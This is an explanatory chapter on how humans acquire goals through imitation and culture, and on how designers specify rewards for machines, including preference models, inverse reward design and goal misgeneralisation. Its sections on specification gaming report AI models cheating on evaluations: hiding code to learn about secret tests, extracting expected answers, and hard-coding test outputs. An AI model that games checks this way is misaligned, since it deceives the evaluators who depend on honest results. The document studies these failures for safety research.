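Genes pass from parents to children, so a new drive takes many generations to spread. Culture, the knowledge and habits that people acquire from one another, can spread within a single generation. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, suggests that watching others may be the most important way people learn new goals. But a child who watches an adult can adopt the goal, the method or both. Psychologists call it *emulation* when a learner aims at the same result by any means, and *imitation* when the learner copies the actions.

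Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) tested whether young chimpanzees and children aged three and four would copy an adult's actions or only the goal. The adult poked a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to get a reward out. The first step was useless because a barrier inside the box kept the stick from reaching the reward. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children tended to copy the whole sequence. When it was transparent and the barrier was visible, the chimpanzees mostly left out the useless step, but the children mostly kept it.

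Researchers call this *over-imitation*, and people don't simply grow out of it. Nicola McGuigan and colleagues (2011) found that adults copied useless steps more faithfully than young children did. There are several explanations:

- Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) argued that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary. In their experiments, children went on copying useless steps even after the researchers had trained them to spot such steps and asked them to leave them out.
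- Ben Kenward (2012) found that children objected when a puppet skipped a useless step, as though it had broken a rule.
- Children may also copy an adult in order to be like the adult, or to be liked.

These explanations imply different goal criteria. If a child only wants the reward, poking the top of the box is a mistake about how to get it. But if the child wants to open the box *properly*, the poke is part of what counts as success, just as walking beside the river is for someone who wants to take the riverside route to the park. The child acts the same way in both cases, but asking the child to hurry or having the adult leave the room might help show which goal the child has.

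How much children over-imitate also varies between societies. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli (2010) found over-imitation among Bushman children in southern Africa and among children in an Australian city. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found very little of it among children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and more among the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers. The tendency to copy faithfully may therefore be partly learned.

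A famous experiment seemed to show that infants can tell when the way someone reaches a goal matters. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) let 14-month-olds watch a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it while using both hands to hold a blanket round herself. A week later, 69% of the first group touched the light with their foreheads, but only 21% of the second group did. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had reasoned about the woman's choice. On this account, they inferred that she must have had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but was only using it as a substitute when her hands were busy.

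Later work has made this hard to believe. To lean forward and touch something with its head, an infant needs to put its hands on the table, as the woman did in the first condition but not in the second. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011), including Bekkering, varied the woman's posture and her reasons separately. Whether infants copied her depended on her posture. They used their heads when they could match her movement to one of their own. Miriam Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. They changed how noticeable such details were and got the opposite of the original pattern. The evidence that older children over-imitate is much stronger than the evidence that infants understand other people's reasons.

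### Whom people copy

Copying every step, even the useless ones, may be a good policy for someone who can't tell which steps are useless. Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Women in parts of the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook might drop the other steps, but she would then be slowly poisoning her family and might not find out for years.

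Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich argue that people depend on many practices of this kind, which no individual could have worked out alone. A learner often can't judge the practice, so it makes sense to judge the people who follow it. In their account, people tend to copy those who are successful, those others defer to (a *prestige bias*) and those who share their sex or language. People also tend to copy the majority.

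Copying the majority has a stronger effect than it may seem. Suppose that a share $p$ of a village follows some custom. If each child copies one adult at random, the share in the next generation stays at about $p$. If each child looks at three adults and does what most of them do, the share becomes

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 60%, it rises to 64.8% in the next generation and about 72% in the one after that, and eventually everyone follows the custom. If another village starts at 40%, the custom dies out there. Two villages with similar surroundings and the same inherited drives can therefore end up with quite different ideas about what is worth doing.

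The prestige bias can spread goals that reduce fitness. A learner can't easily tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, and so may copy all of them, along with the person's goals. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Richerson and Boyd suggest that this contributed to the fall in birth rates in industrial societies. People who put education and a career before a family have fewer children on average, but they are more likely to become teachers, managers and others whom young people look up to. Their ambitions can therefore spread faster than their genes. Economists have other explanations, such as the rising cost of bringing up a child. Under either kind of explanation, couples who choose to have only one child are evidence against the view that people maximise fitness.

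### What culture can't easily instil

Evolutionary psychologists reply that culture acts on minds that evolution has already shaped. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) expect the study of evolved mechanisms to explain much of what social scientists observe, including patterns in language, altruism towards relatives and incest avoidance. On this view, evolved drives make some goals easy for a culture to pass on and others very hard.

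Incest avoidance is Tooby and Cosmides's most detailed case. Inbreeding raises the risk of harmful genes coming together in a child, but people can't see each other's genes. Early humans lived in small groups, where children who spent their first years together were usually close relatives. Tooby and Cosmides therefore propose a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, that treats early closeness as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual interest between those people later.

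Some Israeli kibbutzim, or communal farms, raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in one another, although nobody had forbidden relationships between them and they would have been suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides point out that this avoidance did not increase their fitness. A mechanism that evolved among siblings explains it, whereas a researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness could keep inventing hidden advantages for it indefinitely.

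Under a custom in Taiwan, parents adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son as his future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who hadn't grown up together. The custom could get them to marry, but it apparently couldn't make them desire each other.

The kibbutz evidence is less clear than it once seemed. Many people who grew up in these groups told Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) that they had been attracted to someone in their own group. Culture can also reverse an evolved dislike. Chilli causes a burning pain, and young children reject it, but Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980) found that children in a Mexican village came to like it over a few years of eating with their families, without any special reward. An evolved drive therefore seems to make some goals harder to teach, but not impossible.

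Over long periods, culture can change a population's genes. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. In populations that kept dairy animals, adults who could still digest it had an advantage, and the ability spread. Tooby and Cosmides mention this as one of a few minor exceptions to their claim that human adaptations are much older than farming. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich treat it as a model of how culture and genes shape each other.

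Both sides agree that a tendency to copy prestigious people is an evolved mechanism, and that nobody could acquire a culture without some such mechanism. They disagree mainly about how much these mechanisms determine in advance. Under a general rule such as "copy successful people", history determines nearly all of the content of people's goals, while a mechanism for avoiding incest determines some of that content directly.

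### Goals that people set for themselves

People can have goals that nobody gave them. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people's values began as stand-ins for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. The taste weeds out a harmful choice, as selection would, but with much less harm to the animal. Later mechanisms guard against more distant dangers, as when someone expects a thorn bush to hurt. People can also imagine situations they have never been in and choose one as a goal. Heylighen calls this ability *autotely*, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

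Culture can set goals that are far from any bodily need, as it does in games. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that players accept rules against easier methods because those rules make the game possible. The golfer's goal therefore includes how the ball gets into the hole. People invented that goal, and a player can drop it when the game ends.

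According to Muraven, people's goals form a hierarchy, with a few basic and probably innate goals at the top and more specific ones serving them. An adult who takes up a hobby may be satisfying the same desire for competence that makes a baby explore. This is plausible but would be difficult to refute, since one could connect almost any hobby with competence. Muraven has better evidence that people hold many goals at once and that these conflict, as the desire to explore conflicts with the desire for safety. People weigh how much they value an outcome against their chances of achieving it. They are also more likely to choose a goal they have chosen before, and to drop one when progress is slow or when they have suppressed other desires for too long.

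Heylighen argues that language models can't set goals in this sense, because any goal they form serves one that a user has given them. A narrower question is which goals they choose when the choice is theirs. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and then tried to guess its recipe. Three facts about the game matter for the results:

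- Some recipes had two ingredients and others had four, in an order that the player had to discover.
- Some of the longer recipes built on shorter ones.
- Nobody paid the human players to learn recipes or warned them that a test would follow.

People chose the easier potions 61% of the time and spread their choices almost evenly over the six. They brewed the potion they had chosen in 40% of rounds and got 64% right in the test. Many worked through possible recipes in order, and once they knew several, they tended to cycle through them as if to practise.

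OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had more success than people during the game but did much worse in the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but much better when the potions were replaced with acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also did badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and learned nearly all the recipes, but its 50 runs varied much less than 50 people would have.

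Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores without making their choices much more like people's, and telling them to act like student volunteers had little effect. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison. People played on a screen, while the models read text. Molinaro and colleagues checked whether this difference mattered by letting the newer GPT-5.4 use the original screen, and their conclusions stayed the same.

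They compare GPT-5's repetition to reward hacking, in which a system meets a criterion as written but misses its purpose. However, the game counted a round as a success whenever the player brewed the chosen potion, so repeating a known recipe succeeded every time. Most people gave up some of those successes to learn other recipes, though nobody had asked them to.

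## How do designers set the goal criterion for a machine?

The people in the potion game could decide for themselves what was worth learning, but a machine trained by reinforcement needs a number to increase, and a designer has to decide where that number comes from. The designer usually starts with a purpose that nobody has written down in full and writes a criterion that roughly expresses it. The designer then turns the criterion into a signal that a computer can calculate and trains the system to raise it. Part of the purpose can get lost at each step.

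The system that names the larger of two cities might be meant to help people learn how big places are. The written criterion might be "name the city with more inhabitants", which leaves open whether suburbs count and what the system should do when it is unsure. The signal might be 1 if the system picks the city with the larger population in a table and 0 if it doesn't, so any mistake in the table becomes part of the criterion. Training then changes the network in whatever way raises the signal on the pairs of cities the designer happened to include.

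The same loss occurs when someone gives instructions to a finished system. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that a user's idea of the program they want includes the alternatives they have rejected and their reasons for rejecting them. Little of this gets into the request, which is all the system has to work from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this gap as normal, because what a designer wants is too complex to write out exactly. The system therefore optimises an approximation, called a *proxy reward*.

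*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified if it ranks outputs differently than the designer would. Matching the designer's ranking is a minimum requirement, since the sizes of the rewards also matter when a choice involves a gamble.

### Where the signal comes from

A designer can write the reward as a formula. This works well in a game that already keeps score, but many tasks have no obvious formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to tell from them whether the egg is scrambled. Designers therefore tend to reward something they can measure instead. For example, a designer without reliable population figures might reward the city system for naming the city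 that appears in more newspaper articles.

Designers can also collect demonstrations and train the system to reproduce them. Chatbot developers do this in an early stage that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls instruction fine-tuning. Before this stage, a language model only continues text. In Lambert's example, a model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplies the right name, followed by scraps of unrelated web pages. Demonstrations teach the model to answer a question and stop. However, it also learns the demonstrators' mistakes, and people can't demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape.

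People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce or define. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They assumed that every clip has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A network called a *reward model* learns the values of $r$ that best predict people's choices, and the system trains on those values.

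For the city system, people would compare answers. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people prefer "Heidelberg" to "Bochum" because they have heard of Heidelberg. Then

$$r(\text{Heidelberg}) - r(\text{Bochum}) = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85.$$

A system that only maximises this reward will answer "Heidelberg" every time, not 70% of the time. The 30 people who were right change the size of the gap but not the system's answer.

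Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes no matter how obvious the better clip is. The method needed surprisingly little human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons, though nobody had worked out a formula for one. Christiano and colleagues also had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because a system could otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

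Some answers are easy for a program to check. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code. A program that checked answers against a population table would reward "Bochum", whatever most people believe. It would give a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the system knew, because it wouldn't check how the system reached the answer. The model that answered the Putnam problem after trying one example would also pass a check of its final answer.

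Finally, people can write principles and have another model apply them. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe the best-known version, Constitutional AI. A model revises and evaluates responses according to the principles, and its evaluations are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward. For the city system, a principle such as "prefer an admission of doubt to a guess" could cover cases that a table can't. But the judging model needs accurate information about which city is larger. If it treats fame as size, its evaluations will train the same error into the system.

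A conventional reward model reads a response and returns a numerical score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also describes judges that write a critique first and base the score on it. Its developers failed to train such a judge from an ordinary Llama model but succeeded with a related model that reasons before it responds.

| Source of the signal | Signal for "Heidelberg or Bochum?" | What earns the reward |
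|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | Newspaper articles about the named city | The more famous city |
| Demonstrations | Similarity to answers that people wrote | Whatever those people wrote |
| Preference comparisons | Score from a model of people's choices | The answer most people prefer |
| Automatic check | Match with a population table | "Bochum", however the system reached it |
| Written principles | Verdict of another model | The answer that the judging model thinks fits the principles |

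Developers usually combine several ways of setting the goal criterion. Lambert lists demonstrations, preferences and verifiable rewards as the three methods of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Preferences mostly shape its style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards improve its performance in areas such as mathematics.

### Criteria that are too loose

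A criterion is too loose if an outcome can meet it and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the checker for the city system only checks whether the answer contains the word "Bochum". The system can then get full reward by naming both cities every time. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dust, ejects the dust so that it can collect it again. The paper also cites a real case from a computer game, in which a racing boat circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of language models that pass a set of tests by writing in the expected answers instead of producing code that works in general.

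Loose criteria are hard to avoid. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* cites a theorem by Joar Skalse and others that a proxy is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant. Proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, such as those made by potential-based shaping, are an exception. With any other proxy, some switch from one policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. The theorem doesn't imply that training will make such a switch. Early in training, a higher proxy reward often does go with better work, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. This stops being true later, as the system moves towards outputs unlike those for which the proxy was reliable.

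Evaluators have the same problem when they measure what a finished system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

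METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

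| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If cheating counts as success, the figure measures how well the model can satisfy the checker by any means. If it counts as failure, the figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

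METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. The same model might therefore cheat less on a different test.

### Criteria that are too tight

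The designer of the city system could stop it from naming both cities by accepting only the exact answer "Bochum". But the checker would then reject "It's Bochum", which serves the purpose just as well. A criterion that rejects such outcomes is too tight.

Code is particularly vulnerable to this, since programmers can usually fix a fault in many ways. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used widely to compare models. Each comes from a real fault that someone reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the faulty code, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. Some of these tests come from the original fix, so they may also check for choices its programmer happened to make.

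OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One problem asked for a program to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned, so many working solutions failed.
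- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. The original fix for one mathematical function dealt with three faults, but the problem described only one. Models often repaired that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too tight. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems have tests that are too loose, because a model that passes such a test has no failures to investigate. The faults remained despite a careful review in 2024, when three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faults of this kind.

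A tight criterion can also favour remembering a solution over working one out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from later release notes for the software. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce an original fix or details of the problem text for some of the tasks. A model that remembered the old solution could therefore pass tests that a programmer who solved the problem in a new way would fail.

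### Treating the written reward as evidence

Both kinds of error do the most damage when a system takes the criterion literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should instead treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. Singh and colleagues had shown that a limited learner may do better with a reward that differs from fitness, but this proposal deals with the limits of the designer, who can forget things.

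In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with only grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and drives through it because her reward doesn't penalise lava. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map she tested, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

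*Inverse reward design* turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if that reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment, by the standard of what the designer really wants. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights that Alice wrote for the different kinds of terrain, $\tilde{M}$ is her training environment, and $w$ is a candidate for what she really wants. Then

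$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand. $\tilde{\phi}$ lists how much of each terrain the robot would cross in training if it followed Alice's written reward, so $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were the true reward. $\beta$ is how competent the robot assumes Alice to be. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ corrects for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done. The training maps contain no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is always zero and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about that weight as before.

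The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose crossing a patch of lava is equally likely to bring a reward of −10, 0 or +10, and going round it brings −2. The average reward for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case, −10, and it went round.

They tested the method on simulated maps with 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and its designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The new method still entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to classify some of the lava as the target.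 The difficulty for the new method was finding a weighted sum of the original numbers that would explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and judging how uncertain to be about that sum.

The method also helps when two signs of success stop agreeing. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but afterward the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. A robot that had learned to rely on the second sensor would go to the lava. Training didn't show which sensor Alice cared about, so the robot using inverse reward design went to a square that both registered as the target.

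The city system would have more difficulty. In its training pairs, the larger city is always the more famous one, so the reward is consistent with the designer wanting either the larger city or the more famous one. For Geneva and Chongqing, "Chongqing" earns 1 and "Geneva" earns 0 if the designer wants the larger city, and the rewards are reversed if the designer wants the more famous one. Both answers earn 0 in the worst case, so a cautious system would have no reason to prefer either and would have to ask the designer.

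Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect such questions to be important because a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the system asks the user about the situations it is most uncertain about. Designers can also give the system more evidence at the outset. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these into one reward that fits them all. Designers found this easier than writing one reward for all the environments together, and it gave better results.

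Other limits are harder to remove. The method works only with rewards that its user has made available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features, and noted that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would represent what Alice wants. The robot also has to solve planning problems as part of the calculation, which is slow in a complicated environment. Finally, the method assumes a simple pattern of mistakes, so a designer who always overlooks the same kind of harm would mislead the robot in ways that the formula doesn't allow for.

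### Learning trade-offs by selection

All these methods depend on someone to state, show or judge what they want. Trade-offs, such as when an assistant should bend a rule to complete an urgent task, are among the hardest things to state. Brennan and colleagues argue that machines could learn these trade-offs through selection, much as people acquire the norms of their society, and support the argument with a mathematical model.

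In the model, many copies of a system face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions. Copies that took it reproduce, and the rest disappear. Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A population in which every copy always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task and the environment rewards the task with probability $p$, the population's long-run growth rate is

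$$p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

plus a constant. This is highest when $f = p$, so the fastest-growing population sends 80% of its copies to the task. An individual copy then succeeds only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of the time, when it could have succeeded 80% of the time by always choosing the task.

A designer might instead give the system fixed weights for the two objectives. Brennan and colleagues show that a sufficiently valuable task will then outweigh any rule. They simulated 144 situations that differed in how much the task and the rule mattered, and calculated the best fixed weights. In one group of situations, where humans never rewarded breaking the rule, a system with those weights would break it about 0.5% of the time if the task's value was 1 and about 97% of the time if it was 5.

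They compare this with a learner that counts how often humans have rewarded each action in each situation. With two imaginary observations to start it off, one of each kind, it chooses the task with probability

$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

after $n$ encounters, of which $k$ rewarded the task. It gradually learns firm rules where people hold firm rules, and trade-offs where they make trade-offs. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialisation*.

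A system can also lose what it has learned. Suppose people have rewarded a learner for following the rule 100 times out of 100, so it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. It then moves to a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards it only for doing the task. After another 100 encounters, it breaks the rule half the time. An evaluator who checked one copy at each encounter would probably see a violation within the first 12. A learner that gives more weight to recent events can lose its training in a few encounters, however long that training was.

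Brennan and colleagues found similar behaviour in small neural networks. A network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and went on rehearsing its whole history, came close to the human trade-offs. After 21 encounters per situation in the test environment, it broke firm rules about 12% of the time. Networks that learned only from the latest observation broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. A network trained to repeat its own rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, and didn't match the human frequencies at all.

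This is a serious answer to the problem of writing trade-offs down, but it doesn't solve the problem of loose criteria. The model assumes that the system can't influence which action earns the reward, and that everyone can correctly see which action earned it. GPT-5.6 Sol violated the first assumption when it went after the hidden tests. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover systems that manipulate their evaluators. The copies in the model also don't interact, so it can't show what a system would learn from a society of such systems.

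The city system shows what selection by human approval would produce. Suppose that in 80% of generations the questioner wrongly believes Heidelberg is larger than Bochum, and that every copy faces the same questioner. The best-adapted population answers "Heidelberg" 80% of the time, and more experience brings it closer to 80% without making it more accurate. If each copy has its own questioner, the result is worse, because always answering "Heidelberg" wins the most approval. Designers who use this method set the criterion by choosing the judges.

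Designers may still need to write down some rules. In a situation where people never reward breaking a rule, the counting learner would break it an average of 4.5 times over 139 encounters if an evaluator checked one copy each time. A built-in prohibition would prevent all of these violations, but it can't adapt if the designer was wrong. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population with the prohibition would die out in the model after an average of 20 encounters.

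## Which goal does a trained system pursue when several fit its reward?

A reward can be correct on every training example and still fit more than one goal, as the city system's reward fitted both size and fame. But training produces one particular network, which will give one answer or the other for Geneva and Chongqing. If the network competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In specification gaming, by contrast, the written criterion itself allows the wrong outcome.

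The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same reward. The mistake became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

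One agent can show that this kind of failure happens. To learn which goal to expect, researchers need many agents with different training histories.

### What maze agents learn to look for

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze, which each agent saw as a picture. An agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring, which makes twelve possible goals. Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second goal, one for each of the eight red and black objects, which produced the other 96 agents.

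An agent that has only looked for a red cross could be looking for red things, crosses, or the combination of the two. To find out which, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first over 100 attempts. They also added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs.

The 108 agents never had to choose between two objects in training, so they might have behaved erratically when they did. Brown and Young tested whether the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each object a score, would fit the agents' choices. The test is demanding because an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must choose A over C 88% of the time to fit the model.

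Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent reached more often in each of the rest. The predictions were correct for an average of 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those in which the agent had little or no preference. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including another 190 that trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training gave them no particular reason to.

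Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

The general preference for shape probably comes from the type of network, since earlier researchers had found that similar networks tend to sort images by shape. But it has exceptions. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

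Goals from early in training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither brought it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the new one had less effect. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

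### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences using only the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

An object is a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that records which features it has. Its value to the agent is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a table that controls how strongly training affects each feature and how far the effect spreads to other features. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it in time with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. Simulated training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target of $1/\tau$. If training continues for long enough, the new numbers are

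$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value still falls short of the target, and the rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the features.

The simplest case has a target of 1, starts every feature at zero and treats all features alike. The values then come out as follows:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
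|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent gives the red cross a value of 0.5 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 0.5, split equally between red and the cross. Red therefore becomes stronger, the cross gets half the value it would have had without the first stage, and the diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Brown and Young saw these patterns in their agents. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

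Some features gain value faster than others. If learning starts from zero and uses the values of $S$ that Brown and Young fitted, the cross shape would get about two-thirds of the value of a red cross, while the diamond shape would get only 44% of the value of a red diamond. This explains why one agent looked mainly for a shape and the other mainly for a colour.

For 87.7% of the pairs with a clear preference, the fitted method correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct for 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct for 87.1%, so the order matters less than the table might suggest. Excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object lowers the full method's score to 79.0%. Its errors were only about 1% larger for agents that Brown and Young had left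 out of the fitting.

These are good predictions for a method with 57 fitted numbers, but they come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't say how much an individual result would change with a different random seed. The method also needs a list of the relevant features, which is easy to write for coloured shapes and much harder for the goals a language model might learn.

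### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, gave language models a problem much like the one with the coin. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained each model in two ways, one where the correct answer could be in any position and one where it was always option A. Only correct answers earned a reward in either version, but in the second a model could also earn it by choosing A without doing any mathematics.

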